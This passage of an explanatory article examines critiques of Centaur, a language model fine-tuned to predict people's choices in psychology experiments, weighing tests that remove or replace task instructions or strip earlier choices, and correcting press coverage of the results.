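The losses in the last column are all statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.006 for removing the instructions in multiple-cue judgement and below 0.001 for the other eleven comparisons. Liu and Ding calculated these with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the scores to estimate how much a difference could vary by chance, and corrected for the number of comparisons. They do not specify whether they resampled individual choices or whole participants, which matters because choices by the same person are not independent. It matters most for the bandit, which had only 78 participants. A tenth of them, the usual share for testing, is about eight people.

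Centaur's predictions therefore depend partly on the instructions. Liu and Ding acknowledge that the model "remains sensitive to contextual information" and suggest that the original text may help because it resembles the text used to fine-tune Centaur.

It is harder to tell how large the losses were, because the paper shows the scores for the altered versions only as bars in a chart, without the numbers. The results in the table only set limits. For example, Centaur's NLL in the bandit without instructions must lie between 1.83, its original score, and 2.76, the cognitive model's score. A score near 1.83 would mean that Centaur lost almost nothing, while one near 2.76 would mean that it lost more than it had gained from fine-tuning.

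Centaur can still predict people's choices in the bandit task without the paragraph that explains it, since a score below 2.76 is much better than guessing. It can also do this in the castle game, though it beats guessing by a smaller margin.

### The comparison with Llama

Llama is a harder baseline to beat than the cognitive models on these tasks. It also had an advantage because it was scored on transcripts with the correct instructions. On two tasks, Centaur still predicted people better than Llama did, even when Centaur had no instructions or a misleading instruction. Fine-tuning must have taught Centaur something about how people behave in these tasks that it can use without the instructions.

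On the other two tasks, Centaur no longer outperformed Llama. With the original text, it had led by 0.62 in the bandit task and by 0.09 to 0.16 in the other tasks. Changing the instructions must have removed most or all of its advantage on two of the four tasks, unless the statistical test was too weak to detect what remained. Such a substantial loss counts against the claim that Centaur bypasses its instructions.

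Liu and Ding did not report how Llama itself performs with the altered text, which would help explain the results. If Llama's performance also dropped only slightly without the instructions, the procedure text probably contains enough information for any capable language model to predict these choices. If Llama's performance dropped much more than Centaur's, that would suggest Centaur learned something in fine-tuning, such as the usual patterns of response in each experiment.

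### Did Centaur ignore the misleading instruction?

Centaur clearly did not follow the instruction to always answer J, because doing so would have kept it from beating the cognitive models. But the results do not rule out that the instruction had some effect. Suppose that in the bandit task Centaur moved 60% of its probability to J and divided the remaining 40% among the numbers in the same proportions as before. Each actual choice would then get 0.4 times its original probability, which would raise the NLL by −ln 0.4, or 0.92, from 1.83 to 2.75. Centaur would still be just ahead of the cognitive model.

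Liu and Ding measured how well Centaur matched the participants' choices, but they did not report how much probability it gave to J. That probability would show directly how much the instruction influenced Centaur. Comparing the misleading condition with the instruction-free one would also help, because both lack the original instructions and only the misleading one contains the new rule.

### The conclusion that Liu and Ding draw

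Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on "superficial statistical cues" instead of understanding its instructions. One cue they suggest is the relationship between successive responses, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate. They did not test which cues Centaur uses.

The Zhejiang researchers also argue that limited language comprehension keeps Centaur from becoming a foundation model of cognition, and that language may be the main bottleneck for such models in general. Four tasks are not much evidence for such broad claims. Even the narrower claim about instructions is open to dispute, because the procedure text still reveals much of the task. The researchers don't think their results invalidate the overall approach, but they say the results show that such models should be tested on unusual inputs.

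### From preprint to press release

The journal National Science Open received the paper on 16 September 2025, about two and a half months after the Nature paper came out. Liu and Ding revised it in November, and the journal accepted it on 5 December and published it online on 11 December. It appears in the 2026 volume as a four-page "Perspective", including references. Most of the news coverage followed a press release that Science China Press issued on 12 February 2026, so people often think the study is two months newer than it is.

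A preprint, *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, describes the same three changes in its abstract but presents the results more boldly. The abstract says that Centaur often outperformed both the cognitive models and Llama, but doesn't mention that Centaur beat Llama on only two of the four tasks in the published instruction-free and misleading conditions. It also says that all three changes remove information people need to do the tasks. That is doubtful for the instruction-free gardening task, where the feedback reveals what the keys do, and the published paper reports no test with people.

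### "Please choose option A"

The press release, as reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Illusion*, describes a different experiment, in which the researchers replaced the stems of multiple-choice questions with the instruction "Please choose option A" and Centaur still chose the "correct answers" from the original question database.

Neither the published paper nor the preprint's abstract mentions an option-A test. The description is probably a simplified account of the instruction to output J, but the difference matters. In the actual experiment, the researchers replaced only the opening instructions. Centaur still received the description of each tree, the feedback and the player's earlier responses, so it could make good predictions without having memorized anything. If the researchers had removed the questions and Centaur had still found the correct answers, memorization would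 be the obvious explanation.

The phrase "correct answers" is also misleading. Liu and Ding scored Centaur on how well it predicted people's choices, including their mistakes. In the gardening session shown in Binz and colleagues' preprint, the player plants the first tree and loses 50 points. A model that gave planting a high probability would score well on that trial, even though rejecting the tree was the better choice. In the bandit task, players are exploring, and most of their choices have no set correct answer.

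The press release also omits the finding that Centaur did best with the original instructions, so readers can easily conclude that the instructions made no difference.

Neuroscience News went further, adding that Centaur was "blind to the actual meaning of the prompt" and was "gaming the system". Its staff say in a note at the end that they reviewed the full journal paper, but the article repeats the option-A story and extends the conclusion to Centaur's performance on all 160 tasks. Liu and Ding tested four, and Centaur's performance fell significantly on all four when they changed the text.

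### Other coverage and the 64% figure

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* also repeats the option-A description and reports that Centaur could predict and simulate behaviour with "up to 64% accuracy" across a series of experiments. That figure comes from a single simulation, in which Centaur predicted other people's moves in economic games. The Nature paper gives no such accuracy for the experiments overall. Centaur's typical probability across all tasks is coincidentally also 0.64, but that is not an accuracy.

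The article is more useful for its interviews. Ding compares Centaur to an overprepared student who has learned tricks for guessing the answers. He points out that such tricks can go unnoticed if the training and test data contain the same shortcuts. This describes the concern better than the article's strict definition of overfitting, which does not fit a model that predicts new participants well.

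Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, told Live Science that the new results do not refute the broader research programme. He noted that Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and that Centaur still did best with the intact text. But he thought they had done enough to "shift the burden of proof". The researchers behind the Nature paper had not responded to Live Science's questions before it published the article.

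Unlike outlets that relied on the press release, The Brighter Side of News quotes the instruction about the letter J in its article *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*. The article also reports how many tasks Centaur won under each condition, and that the model performed best with the original instructions.

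## How much of Centaur's accuracy comes from people's earlier choices?

Liu and Ding suggested that Centaur may pick up on relationships between a person's successive responses. On two of their four tasks, it beat the cognitive models even when given only those responses. Other researchers have examined this more closely by removing either the task or the earlier choices and scoring Centaur on what remained.

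### Why one choice predicts the next

A person's choices in an experiment are rarely independent of their earlier ones. Some people keep pressing the same key, some alternate, and many drift from one option to another as the session goes on. A model can use this sequential dependence to predict choices without any information about the task.

Suppose a person with two options repeats their last choice 80% of the time. A model that knows only this gives a probability of 0.8 to the last key and 0.2 to the other. Its average score is

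NLL = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50

compared with 0.69 for guessing. A person who alternates 80% of the time is just as predictable. The model scores 0.22 when the person repeats and 1.61 when they switch, so its average looks good even though it contains nothing about why people switch.

Earlier choices can also carry information about the task. For example, a run of presses on one key in a slot-machine game suggests that this machine has been paying out. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) tested this with simulated players in a four-option game whose payouts drift. Networks trained on the choices alone predicted far better than guessing, even when the simulated players had no built-in tendency to repeat themselves. A Llama model scored 0.475 without the rewards and 0.392 with them, while guessing scored 1.386 (lower is better). The choices alone gave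 it about 92% of the improvement over guessing that it achieved with both choices and rewards. Predicting well from earlier choices therefore doesn't show that either the player or the model is just repeating the last key.

### Removing the task, then removing the history

Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu ran the first direct test in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025). They divided Centaur's input text into the person's earlier choices and all other information about the task, then removed one or the other.

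Oh and Gobet reconstructed how these tests worked. The tests covered four experiments, including the spatially correlated bandit and multiple-cue judgement. For the bandit, Xie and Zhu removed the purpose of the game, the explanation of how rewards were arranged and all the feedback. They kept the list of options, a repeated marker for each block and the choices. For multiple-cue judgement, they removed the cue values, which are the only basis for a judgement. This left two sentences of instruction and a series of answers, each a number from one to nine.

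Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the text contained no psychological task. For other tasks, Xie and Zhu left the task in the text but removed people's earlier choices, so Centaur had to predict each response in isolation, and it did worse than the cognitive models. In one of these tasks, people choose between two products using the ratings of four experts. From these two results, Xie and Zhu concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from sequential dependence between people's choices, and that it may have learned a shortcut insensitive to the task.

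Later scores from Oh and Gobet help show how large the first effect is. In a very similar test, Centaur scored 2.62 on the bandit from choice history alone (lower is better), compared with 2.76 for the cognitive model and 1.82 for Centaur with the full text. Centaur still beat the cognitive model after losing half of its improvement over guessing, which reflects the weakness of the cognitive model as much as the strength of the shortcut. On multiple-cue judgement, Centaur and the cognitive model were about level, at 1.94 and 1.92. A model that was insensitive to the task would not have lost so much on either test.

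The second result, Centaur's poor performance on isolated questions, may be due to how few of them its training included. Centaur was trained on whole sessions, and in a session of 100 choices only the first has no choices before it, so about 1% of the training signal from that session comes from predicting without history. Poor performance for this reason would still be a weakness, but a different one from ignoring the task when the history is available.

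### What choice history can do alone

Oh and Gobet extended the test to 32 experiments from Psych-101 and removed information in steps. They first deleted the instructions, then replaced the details of what people saw and were told with vague phrases such as "some points", and finally removed the trial descriptions too. In the last two steps, they kept a minimal statement of the possible responses. The participant's choices stayed in the text throughout.

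The table shows some of their results for Centaur itself, next to the published scores of the cognitive models. Lower is better.

| Task | Centaur, full text | Centaur, choice history only | Cognitive model | Even guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| choices13k (gambles) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Iowa gambling task (four decks of cards) | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.39 |
| Multi-task reinforcement learning (castle game) | 0.57 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
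| Spatially correlated bandit | 1.82 | 2.62 | 2.76 | 3.40 |
| Multiple-cue judgement | 1.14 | 1.94 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
| Weather prediction | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Expert ratings of two products | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

On choices13k, Centaur predicted people's choices between gambles better without seeing the gambles than the cognitive model did when it saw them. People's earlier choices alone were nearly as useful as the full text in the Iowa gambling task, where people draw cards from decks with different wins and losses, but they were useless for weather prediction and expert ratings.

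Of the 32 experiments, 28 have a published score for a cognitive model. Using only people's earlier choices, Centaur beat that score in eight of them, including the gardening task, whose baseline is suspiciously poor, and did worse in the other 20. The comparison is rough because the five horizon experiments share one baseline score, as do the three two-step experiments. Xie and Zhu's first finding therefore holds for a substantial minority of tasks.

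To compare experiments, Oh and Gobet calculated how much of a model's improvement over guessing survives each change:

R = (ln k − NLL with altered text) / (ln k − NLL with full text)

Here k is the number of options. R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. Across the 27 experiments with a clear value of k, eight of their smaller models averaged an R of 0.84 without the instructions, −0.12 with the details masked and −0.26 with choice history alone. They concluded that these models depend mostly on what participants saw and were told, and that choice history alone isn't enough.

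Their scores for Centaur give a similar average for choice history alone, −0.24. But the median is +0.24, so about a quarter of the improvement remained in a typical experiment. A few very low values pull the average down, and some of them are misleading. In the two-step task, a player who lands on a planet chooses between that planet's two aliens. Without the planet's name, a reader can't tell which two are available, so an even guess has to cover all four aliens and scores 1.39. Oh and Gobet still use 0.69, the score for an even guess between two options, as the chance level. Centaur's scores of 1.03 to 1.23 on the two-step experiments therefore look worse than guessing, although much of the loss comes from not knowing the options.

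The altered text can also confuse a model. In the Iowa gambling task, Centaur scored 1.08 when only the instructions were missing, which is worse than its 0.97 from the choices alone. More information led to worse predictions. A test on stripped transcripts shows what Centaur does with unfamiliar text, and it may understate how much the choices could reveal to a model trained on them alone, like the networks in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*

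### Beating a noise ceiling

Oh and Gobet always kept the earlier choices, so their experiments show whether those choices are enough for Centaur to predict accurately, but not whether it can do so without them. Binz and colleagues' analysis of the noise ceiling in the Nature paper provides some evidence on the second question.

A noise ceiling is an estimate of the best possible prediction, given that people do not always answer the same question the same way. Suppose 70% of people choose lottery A over lottery B. However well it captures how people weigh risks, a model that sees only the lotteries can do no better than give A a probability of 0.7, which scores 0.61 on average.

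But a model that can also tell from earlier answers whether a person tends to avoid risk can beat it.

In most of Psych-101, responses depend on earlier trials, which makes the ceiling hard to estimate. The Nature team estimated it for only two experiments, choices13k and a study of choices between sooner and later rewards. Centaur substantially exceeded the estimated ceiling in both, which the team attributed to patterns in the context that a standard ceiling does not account for. When Centaur was not given the rest of the session, it only matched the cognitive models and reached roughly half of the ceiling.

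Almost all of Centaur's lead over the cognitive models, 0.23 in both experiments, therefore seems to depend on that context. The shortfall against the ceiling means that the questions contain predictable structure that Centaur does not capture when it sees them in isolation, which the headline score does not show. Earlier work that Oh and Gobet describe suggests that a model could capture more of it. In that work, a neural network trained on about 13,000 such gambles found regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed.

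According to Oh and Gobet, however, the study of sooner and later rewards used an adaptive procedure, in which each offer depends on the person's previous answer. This helps researchers find the point at which someone is indifferent between the two rewards. The earlier offers and answers therefore reveal a lot about where that point lies, and a model that ignored them would waste information the experiment was designed to produce.

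However, people's earlier choices don't explain all the variability in their later ones. In the horizon task, players have either one free choice or six, and their choices are harder to predict when they have six. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) used recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from step to step, to check whether experience from earlier games explains the difference. The difference remained even when the networks had that information.

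### When history and task work together

By a rough calculation, part of Centaur's accuracy on choices13k seems to come from combining choice history with the gamble, so it can't be credited to either one alone. Choice history alone improves on guessing by 0.13. The gamble alone improves on it by about 0.03, if Centaur's independent predictions score the same as the cognitive model's. With both, Centaur improves on guessing by 0.26, about 0.10 more than the two separate gains added together.

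The expert-ratings task shows how such a combination can work. In one problem from the Nature paper, four experts have been right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The first and last recommend product A, and the last three recommend product B, so the last expert recommends both. A person who counts recommendations chooses B, by three to two. A person who follows the most reliable expert with a preference chooses A. Neither the ratings nor a list of earlier key presses is enough on its own to identify which rule a person is using. But if the model has both the earlier ratings and the earlier choices, it can infer which rule the person tends to follow and apply it to the new products.

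This fits the results for that task. Centaur scores 0.06 with the full text and 0.74, slightly worse than guessing, with the choices alone. With the ratings but no earlier choices, it does worse than the cognitive model in Xie and Zhu's test. Centaur may have been using a person's earlier choices to interpret the task as that person does, so a large drop in accuracy after removing them does not show that it was copying them.

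### Is it a fault to use history?

A model that predicts the next response in a session can reasonably use a person's earlier choices, because people repeat themselves. A single past event can also affect later choices more than a running average of the person's rewards would suggest. A model with access to the full sequence can represent such effects, which many simple learning models can't do.

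A good average score can hide the fact that a model ignores the task. If most choices in an experiment repeat the previous one, a model can score well while failing to predict when a reward, a new rule or a different question leads people to switch. Those switches are often what the experiment was designed to study. Scoring repeated and switched choices separately would expose this problem. In the earlier example, a model that uses only the repetition rate scores 1.61 on every switch, so a model that uses the task should do clearly better on switches while still scoring well on repeats.

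As another check, Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of the earlier trials. In one experiment, people see three objects at a time and pick the odd one out. The order should not matter there because the sets are independent, but it should matter in the adaptive study of sooner and later rewards. For each prediction, the researchers tried 50 random orders and measured how much the models' probabilities varied. The fine-tuned models' probabilities barely varied in the odd-one-out task but did vary in the reward study.

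This result counts against the idea that such models simply copy the last key in every task, since shuffling would then have changed their predictions in both tasks. It is weaker evidence that they use history well, because a model could also pass by ignoring the earlier trials in the odd-one-out task and copying the last answer in the reward study. The test covered only one task of each kind and used the smaller models, not Centaur.

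Whether reliance on history is a problem also depends on how Centaur is used. If researchers use it as a virtual laboratory to try out a new experiment, there are no earlier human choices to learn from, and a model that merely repeats could repeat only its own first response. The scores without history matter more for this use, but Centaur has them for only a few tasks. They aren't all discouraging. In the software studies by Lehmen and colleagues, Centaur's lead over Llama grew without the earlier answers.

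*S1CogBench* (2026), a set of cognitive experiments for testing decision models, treats complete, summarised, shortened and absent histories as different information conditions. Applying this to Psych-101 would mean giving Centaur and each cognitive model the same amounts of history and reporting a separate score for each amount.

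## Do these results show that Centaur does not understand its instructions?

Removing or replacing the instructions showed that Centaur can often predict people's choices without the correct ones. Liu and Ding draw a stronger conclusion, that Centaur "does not truly understand instructions in cognitive tasks". Their reasoning can be laid out as an argument:

1. If Centaur understood and followed its instructions, its predictions would fall to about chance, and below those of the cognitive models, once the text no longer described the task.
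2. If Centaur understood and followed an instruction always to output J, it would do so, and its predictions would no longer match people's behaviour.
3. Neither happened. Without instructions, and with the misleading one, Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. With only the choices left, it beat them on two.
4. Therefore Centaur does not understand its instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

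The two "if" statements are the weak points. A model can understand instructions and still do well without them if the rest of the text reveals the same information. It can also understand an order and predict that a particular person won't follow it.

### A method from language tests

The idea of removing essential input comes from natural language inference, a test of language understanding in which a model labels one sentence (the hypothesis) true, false or undetermined given another (the premise). SNLI, a widely used dataset, has 570,000 such pairs. Its premises are image captions, and online workers wrote the hypotheses.

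In 2018, teams led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak found that models could often give the right answer from the hypothesis alone, using clues in the workers' wording. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, report that one such model beat the strategy of always giving the most common answer by 35 percentage points on SNLI.

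As *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) explains, the 2018 researchers showed that the dataset contained these clues by training new models on the hypotheses alone. This result does not show whether a model trained on both sentences relies on the clues.

Srikanth and Rudinger tested this by editing the text instead of deleting it. One hypothesis read "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", and its premise described a girl walking an ox through a green field. They rewrote the premise so that an ox carried her through the Sahara, which made the hypothesis true. They made 300 such edits to SNLI examples, chosen because a simpler model had got them right from clues. A language model trained on both sentences gave the new correct answer in about 73% of cases, but in only 42% of those where an undetermined hypothesis became true. The model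 mostly used the premise even though the clues were available. They conclude that success on partial input is a warning sign that a model might be ignoring the rest but doesn't prove it.

Liu and Ding tested Centaur itself, not a new model trained on reduced text, so their results bear directly on what Centaur can do. But they still don't show that Centaur does not understand its instructions, because it may use the instructions when it has them and fall back on other information when it doesn't.

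Centaur's task also differs from language inference, where the meaning of the two sentences determines the right answer. Centaur has to predict what a person did, and even a model that understood the task perfectly could legitimately use that person's earlier behaviour as evidence.

The test can mislead in the other direction too. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes SNLI examples that a model gets wrong from the hypothesis alone but right when it is also given the last noun of the premise. If the noun is "camera" and the hypothesis is about a child crying, the answer tends to be "false", apparently because children in captions smile at cameras. A model that needs the premise may therefore need only one word of it. Similarly, Centaur might use a word like "planet" to recognise an experiment and then apply response patterns it learned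 for that experiment. Its accuracy would then fall without the instructions even if it did not understand them.

### What a good score without instructions can show

The prediction that Centaur's performance should fall to chance holds only if the remaining text does not reveal the task. In the instruction-free gardening game, the remaining text does reveal the task, because a single line of feedback can show which key plants a tree.

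An average over a long session also hides what happens at the start, where instructions matter most. The 320 players of the gardening game made an average of 600 choices each. If a model without the instructions predicted badly at first, and its extra errors added 6 to the summed NLL before its predictions improved, its average NLL over 600 choices would rise by only 0.01. Centaur's lead over the cognitive model in this game was much larger, at 0.53.

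Oh and Gobet roughly measured how much the instructions add across many experiments. They stripped the transcripts in three steps and divided the total loss of accuracy in their eight smaller models among those steps. Removing the instructions accounted for 12.5% of the loss, masking the details of what people saw and were told for 75.7%, and deleting what was left of the trial descriptions for 11.7%.

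Removing the instructions reduced performance only slightly, as one would expect if the procedure text mostly repeats their content, whether or not the models understand them. Masking the details reduced performance much more, which counts against an explanation based only on superficial cues. If the models had relied on the layout of the transcripts and the sequence of key presses, masking would have had little effect, because it left both in place. However, these figures are averages for other models, and they concern the use of stimuli and feedback more than the use of instructions.

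Liu and Ding's preprint claims that people need the removed information. Researchers could test this by asking volunteers to read the altered transcripts and estimate the probability of each next response, then scoring them in the same way as Centaur. If the volunteers also beat the cognitive models, beating them could not be a sign of failing to understand. In the gardening game, volunteers could beat the cognitive model just by guessing.

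Centaur's unusually large leads on the four chosen tasks make it even harder to generalise from the results. On weather prediction, it leads the cognitive model by only about 0.07. If missing instructions reduced Centaur's lead by 0.1, it would fall behind on weather prediction but stay ahead on all four chosen tasks.

Centaur still did best with the original text, perhaps because, as Liu and Ding suggest, that text resembles its training data. Two more versions of each transcript could test this explanation. One would reword the correct instructions so that the text is unfamiliar but means the same thing. The other would use instructions from a different experiment in Psych-101, which are familiar but wrong. If Centaur responds to meaning, it should do better with the reworded instructions. If familiarity explains why it did best with the original text, it should do about as well or better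 with the wrong ones.

### Predicting someone who breaks the rule

The misleading instruction is a less decisive test than it looks, even though it directly contradicts how people behaved, because Centaur's training never rewarded it for obeying instructions. Binz and colleagues started with the base version of Llama, which had learned to continue text but had not gone through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. They then fine-tuned it on transcripts in which "you" is the participant, and the model's job is to predict what that person does next.

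If the participant keeps pressing other keys, a good forecaster should soon stop expecting J. Imagine someone who reads the J rule and is 90% sure that the participant will follow it. The forecaster assumes that a rule-follower slips 1% of the time, and that anyone else presses J or the other key with equal probability. Then the participant presses the other key. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this person follows the J rule becomes

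(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.15

A second press of the other key lowers it to 0.4%.

| Presses of the other key so far | Probability that the person follows the rule | Probability that the next press is J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.50 |

This forecaster understood the rule and at first expected the participant to follow it. After two trials, the forecaster's predictions were almost the same as they would have been without the rule.

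The initial mistake can also add only a limited amount to the NLL. Because the forecaster starts with a 10% probability that the participant ignores the rule, it always gives the whole sequence of choices at least a tenth of the probability that even odds would give it. Its summed NLL can therefore exceed that of even odds by at most −ln 0.1, or 2.3, which is 0.004 per choice over 600 choices. Starting out 99.9% sure that the participant follows the rule would raise the limit to 6.9, or about 0.01 per choice. A model that kept expecting J would instead be penalized heavily throughout the session.

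Liu and Ding used the misleading instruction to stop Centaur from inferring the original one. But the procedure text was still there, so Centaur could infer the task from it and detect that the participant was not following the new rule. In tasks where J was not one of the keys, the first response broke the rule. In the gardening example printed in their paper, the first press is J, and the player does not break the rule until they plant a tree.

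Centaur may work like the forecaster, or it may have ignored the strange paragraph altogether. We would expect a good average score either way, so we can't tell from the score which is true.

Srikanth and Rudinger avoided this problem because their edits changed the right answer. A second annotator labelled the edited examples without seeing the intended answers, and the labels agreed well with those answers. The Centaur test changed the instruction but kept the same human choices, so a model that obeyed the new instruction would have predicted those choices less accurately.

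### What would test understanding more directly?

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) distinguish accounts of understanding based on what a system can do from accounts based on what it represents internally. They also ask researchers to specify which system they mean and what it is supposed to understand. Liu and Ding don't define understanding, but their J test checks for the ability to do what the instruction demands. Centaur is meant to predict what people do after they read an instruction, which is a different ability.

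The philosopher James Woodward's account of understanding suggests one way to test that ability. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, grasping how something works means being able to answer questions about what would happen if things had been different. For Centaur, the test is whether its predictions change in the right way when the instructions change.

The first trial is a good test because the participant has not yet done anything that could outweigh the instructions. Researchers could give Centaur the J rule and the first tree, then compare the probability it assigns to J with the probabilities under the original instructions and under no instructions. If J were no more likely under the J rule, Centaur would be ignoring a clear rule that nothing in the record contradicted, which would be much stronger evidence for the Zhejiang researchers' conclusion. If the probability of J were very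 high at first and fell after the participant broke the rule, Centaur would be behaving like the forecaster.

This test needs no new human data, and Liu and Ding have published their analysis scripts. The wording of their rule should change, though, because no participant would be told to "output" a character on seeing a "token". "Press J in every round, whatever the tree looks like" would fit the transcripts better. A weak response would still be hard to interpret, because Centaur has had little training in predicting without any history.

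Researchers could also change only one fact in the instructions. The spatially correlated bandit suits this test because only its instructions explain that neighbouring options give similar rewards. Researchers could keep that statement in one version and replace it in the other with a statement that neighbouring options are unrelated. Suppose the participant has tried only option 8 and earned many points. If Centaur uses the statement, it should give options 7 and 9 a higher probability in the first version than in the second. The two texts would have the same length, style and list of options, so none of these could explain a difference.

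Researchers need data from people who did the same task under different instructions to know whether such a change is the right size. Such data exist for the two-step task. Carolina Feher da Silva and colleagues found that more intuitive instructions led people to plan more using the game's structure.

Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, included this finding in a test of CORE, a much smaller model that they built from established principles of memory and learning. They ran CORE through the experiments and checked whether its choices showed the effects that the original researchers had reported. CORE did not reproduce the effect of the instructions. The effect may have been absent, or it may have been too weak to reach statistical significance, as were six of the 17 effects CORE missed. The paper reports this test only for CORE and reduced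 versions of it. Running the same test on Centaur would provide more evidence about its use of instructions than another average score would.

### How the two sides have responded

Ding told Live Science that he and Liu did not intend to deny Centaur's value, but to separate "performing well" from "performing well for the right reasons". The distinction is sound, but neither the Nature paper's main scores nor the altered transcripts can settle which of the two applies. The altered transcripts show that Centaur can use information other than the instructions, but not which information it uses when the instructions are intact.

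Ding also argued that researchers should test whether a model can solve tasks that draw on the same knowledge as its training tasks but were not part of its training. Binz and colleagues had run some tests like this with the magic carpets, the three-armed bandit and the logic questions, and Live Science notes that Liu and Ding did not address those results. But none of those tests changed only the instructions, so they don't answer the objection.

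Chris Burr's view that the new study shifts the burden of proof is reasonable for some claims about Centaur but not for others. There is good evidence that Centaur can predict the choices of new participants in familiar experiments, and the altered transcripts do not weaken that evidence. But Binz and colleagues also claim that Centaur can predict and simulate behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language". At the start of a new experiment, Centaur has no earlier choices to draw on, and often only the instructions describe what is new. For this claim, it is fair to ask Centaur's makers to show that its predictions change correctly when the instructions change. Burr himself thinks Centaur provides, at best, "behaviourist-style evidence for a linguistically reduced slice of cognition".

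Centaur's makers have not answered the criticism in detail. They had not replied to Live Science by May 2026. That month, Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur outperformed its base model on new tasks, which they took as evidence of "a substantial degree of generalization". This result is relevant to the charge that Centaur only learned patterns specific to its training experiments, but they did not discuss the tests with altered instructions.

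In October 2026, Binz and Schulz called Centaur a "black-box" model and wrote that a good fit to human choices is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of cognition. This is close to Ding's distinction, although they cite neither Liu and Ding nor Xie and Zhu. Their remedy is to check whether a model reproduces known behavioural effects when it makes its own choices, whereas the critics change what the model reads.

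### Is language comprehension the bottleneck?

The experiment can't support Liu and Ding's broader suggestion that language comprehension "may remain the key bottleneck" for general models of cognition. It tested one model, which Binz and colleagues built on a 2024 base model and trained for a single purpose. Without scores on the altered transcripts for Llama and for a model trained to follow instructions, there is no way to tell whether any weakness came from language models in general, from this base model or from the fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues warn about generalizing in this way from one trained system to a whole class of systems.

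Later work also suggests that better instruction-following does not by itself make a model better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions across several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. The instruction-trained versions predicted people less well, and the gap grew from an average effect size (d) of 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. One explanation is that this training teaches models to give good answers, while participants often give poor ones.

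Newer generations of the base models, however, were better at predicting people's behavior. Better command of language may have contributed to that improvement, so comprehension may still matter. But these results do show that following instructions is a different skill from predicting how people who received instructions will behave.

CORE offers another check because it has almost no knowledge of language. It has about 450,000 parameters, and Binz and Schulz trained it from scratch only on transcripts of experiments. On new sessions from 62 studies, its average NLL works out at 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.65 for Centaur. The comparison favours CORE, which had trained on other sessions from all 62 studies, while several of the studies were new to Centaur. Even so, CORE predicted people well in familiar experiments without being able to hold a conversation or explain a rule, so language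 comprehension can't be the main obstacle in those experiments.

Understanding instructions may well matter more in tasks that depend on the meaning of words. CORE reproduced all 11 effects tested in studies of exploration, but only 7 of 12 in language and social judgement. Binz and Schulz think this is because many of the language and social tasks draw on knowledge that people acquire outside the laboratory. Their explanation is as much about knowledge of the world as about understanding instructions.

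In 2026, the bottleneck is even harder to defend as a claim about AI in general. To prepare the data for CORE, Binz and Schulz had one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, convert the experiments into transcripts and another, Claude Fable 5.1, verify them. AI agents also wrote a working simulator for each experiment, along with a script to test the main effects from the original paper. To do this, the agents had to work out what participants saw, which responses they could give and what followed from each one. In *An AI Agent Never Gets Bored* (2026), an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, Binz says he hardly writes code himself any more. He describes the task to an AI assistant and checks the result, because "glitches still happen".

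These systems can build an experiment from a description of it. Predicting what participants will do is a separate problem, because people may misread the instructions, forget them or lose interest halfway through.

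## Does Centaur behave like a person when it runs on its own?

Most of the scores so far measure how well Centaur predicts a person's next choice from that person's record. Researchers who want to use Centaur in place of participants have no such record, so they run open-loop simulations. They give it the instructions, let it choose, tell it what the choice earned and let it choose again until the experiment ends.

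### Predicting a choice and producing a run

In theory, a perfect predictor would also be a perfect simulator. Leaving out stimuli and feedback for brevity, the probability of a whole run of T choices is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(C₁, …, C_T) = P(C₁) × P(C₂ | C₁) × … × P(C_T | C₁, …, C_T₋₁)

If a model gave the right probability for every choice, given the choices before it, sampling its choices one at a time would produce each possible run as often as people do. Real models get these probabilities only roughly right, and an average negative log-likelihood (NLL) doesn't show where the errors are.

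In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova and colleagues illustrate the problem with a reversal learning task. Players choose between two slot machines, one of which pays out more often. Partway through, the machines swap odds without warning, and a good player notices and switches. A repetition model ignores the rewards and repeats its last choice with a fixed probability.

Suppose a person plays 100 rounds, picking machine 1 in the first 55 and machine 2 in the rest. A model that repeats the previous choice with a probability of 0.99 correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, for an NLL of about 0.06. It misses only the switch to machine 2, the choice that shows the person has learned something. When the model runs on its own, it picks a random machine and stays with it for an average of 100 rounds, regardless of the rewards.

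When Centaur predicts a person's choices, the transcript records what the person actually did, so a bad prediction doesn't affect later ones. In an open-loop simulation, an odd choice stays in the history and affects later choices. The run can drift into sequences that hardly any person produced and that were therefore absent from Centaur's training data. Centaur's ability to pick up a person's habits may make this worse. A few chance repetitions at the start look like the record of someone who always repeats, and the most likely continuation of such a record is more repetition.

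### The simulations in the Nature paper

Binz and colleagues agree that open-loop simulation is arguably "a much stronger test" than prediction. They ran three such simulations. One used the game about predicting other people's moves, and the other two used the horizon task and the two-step task, both of which are in Psych-101.

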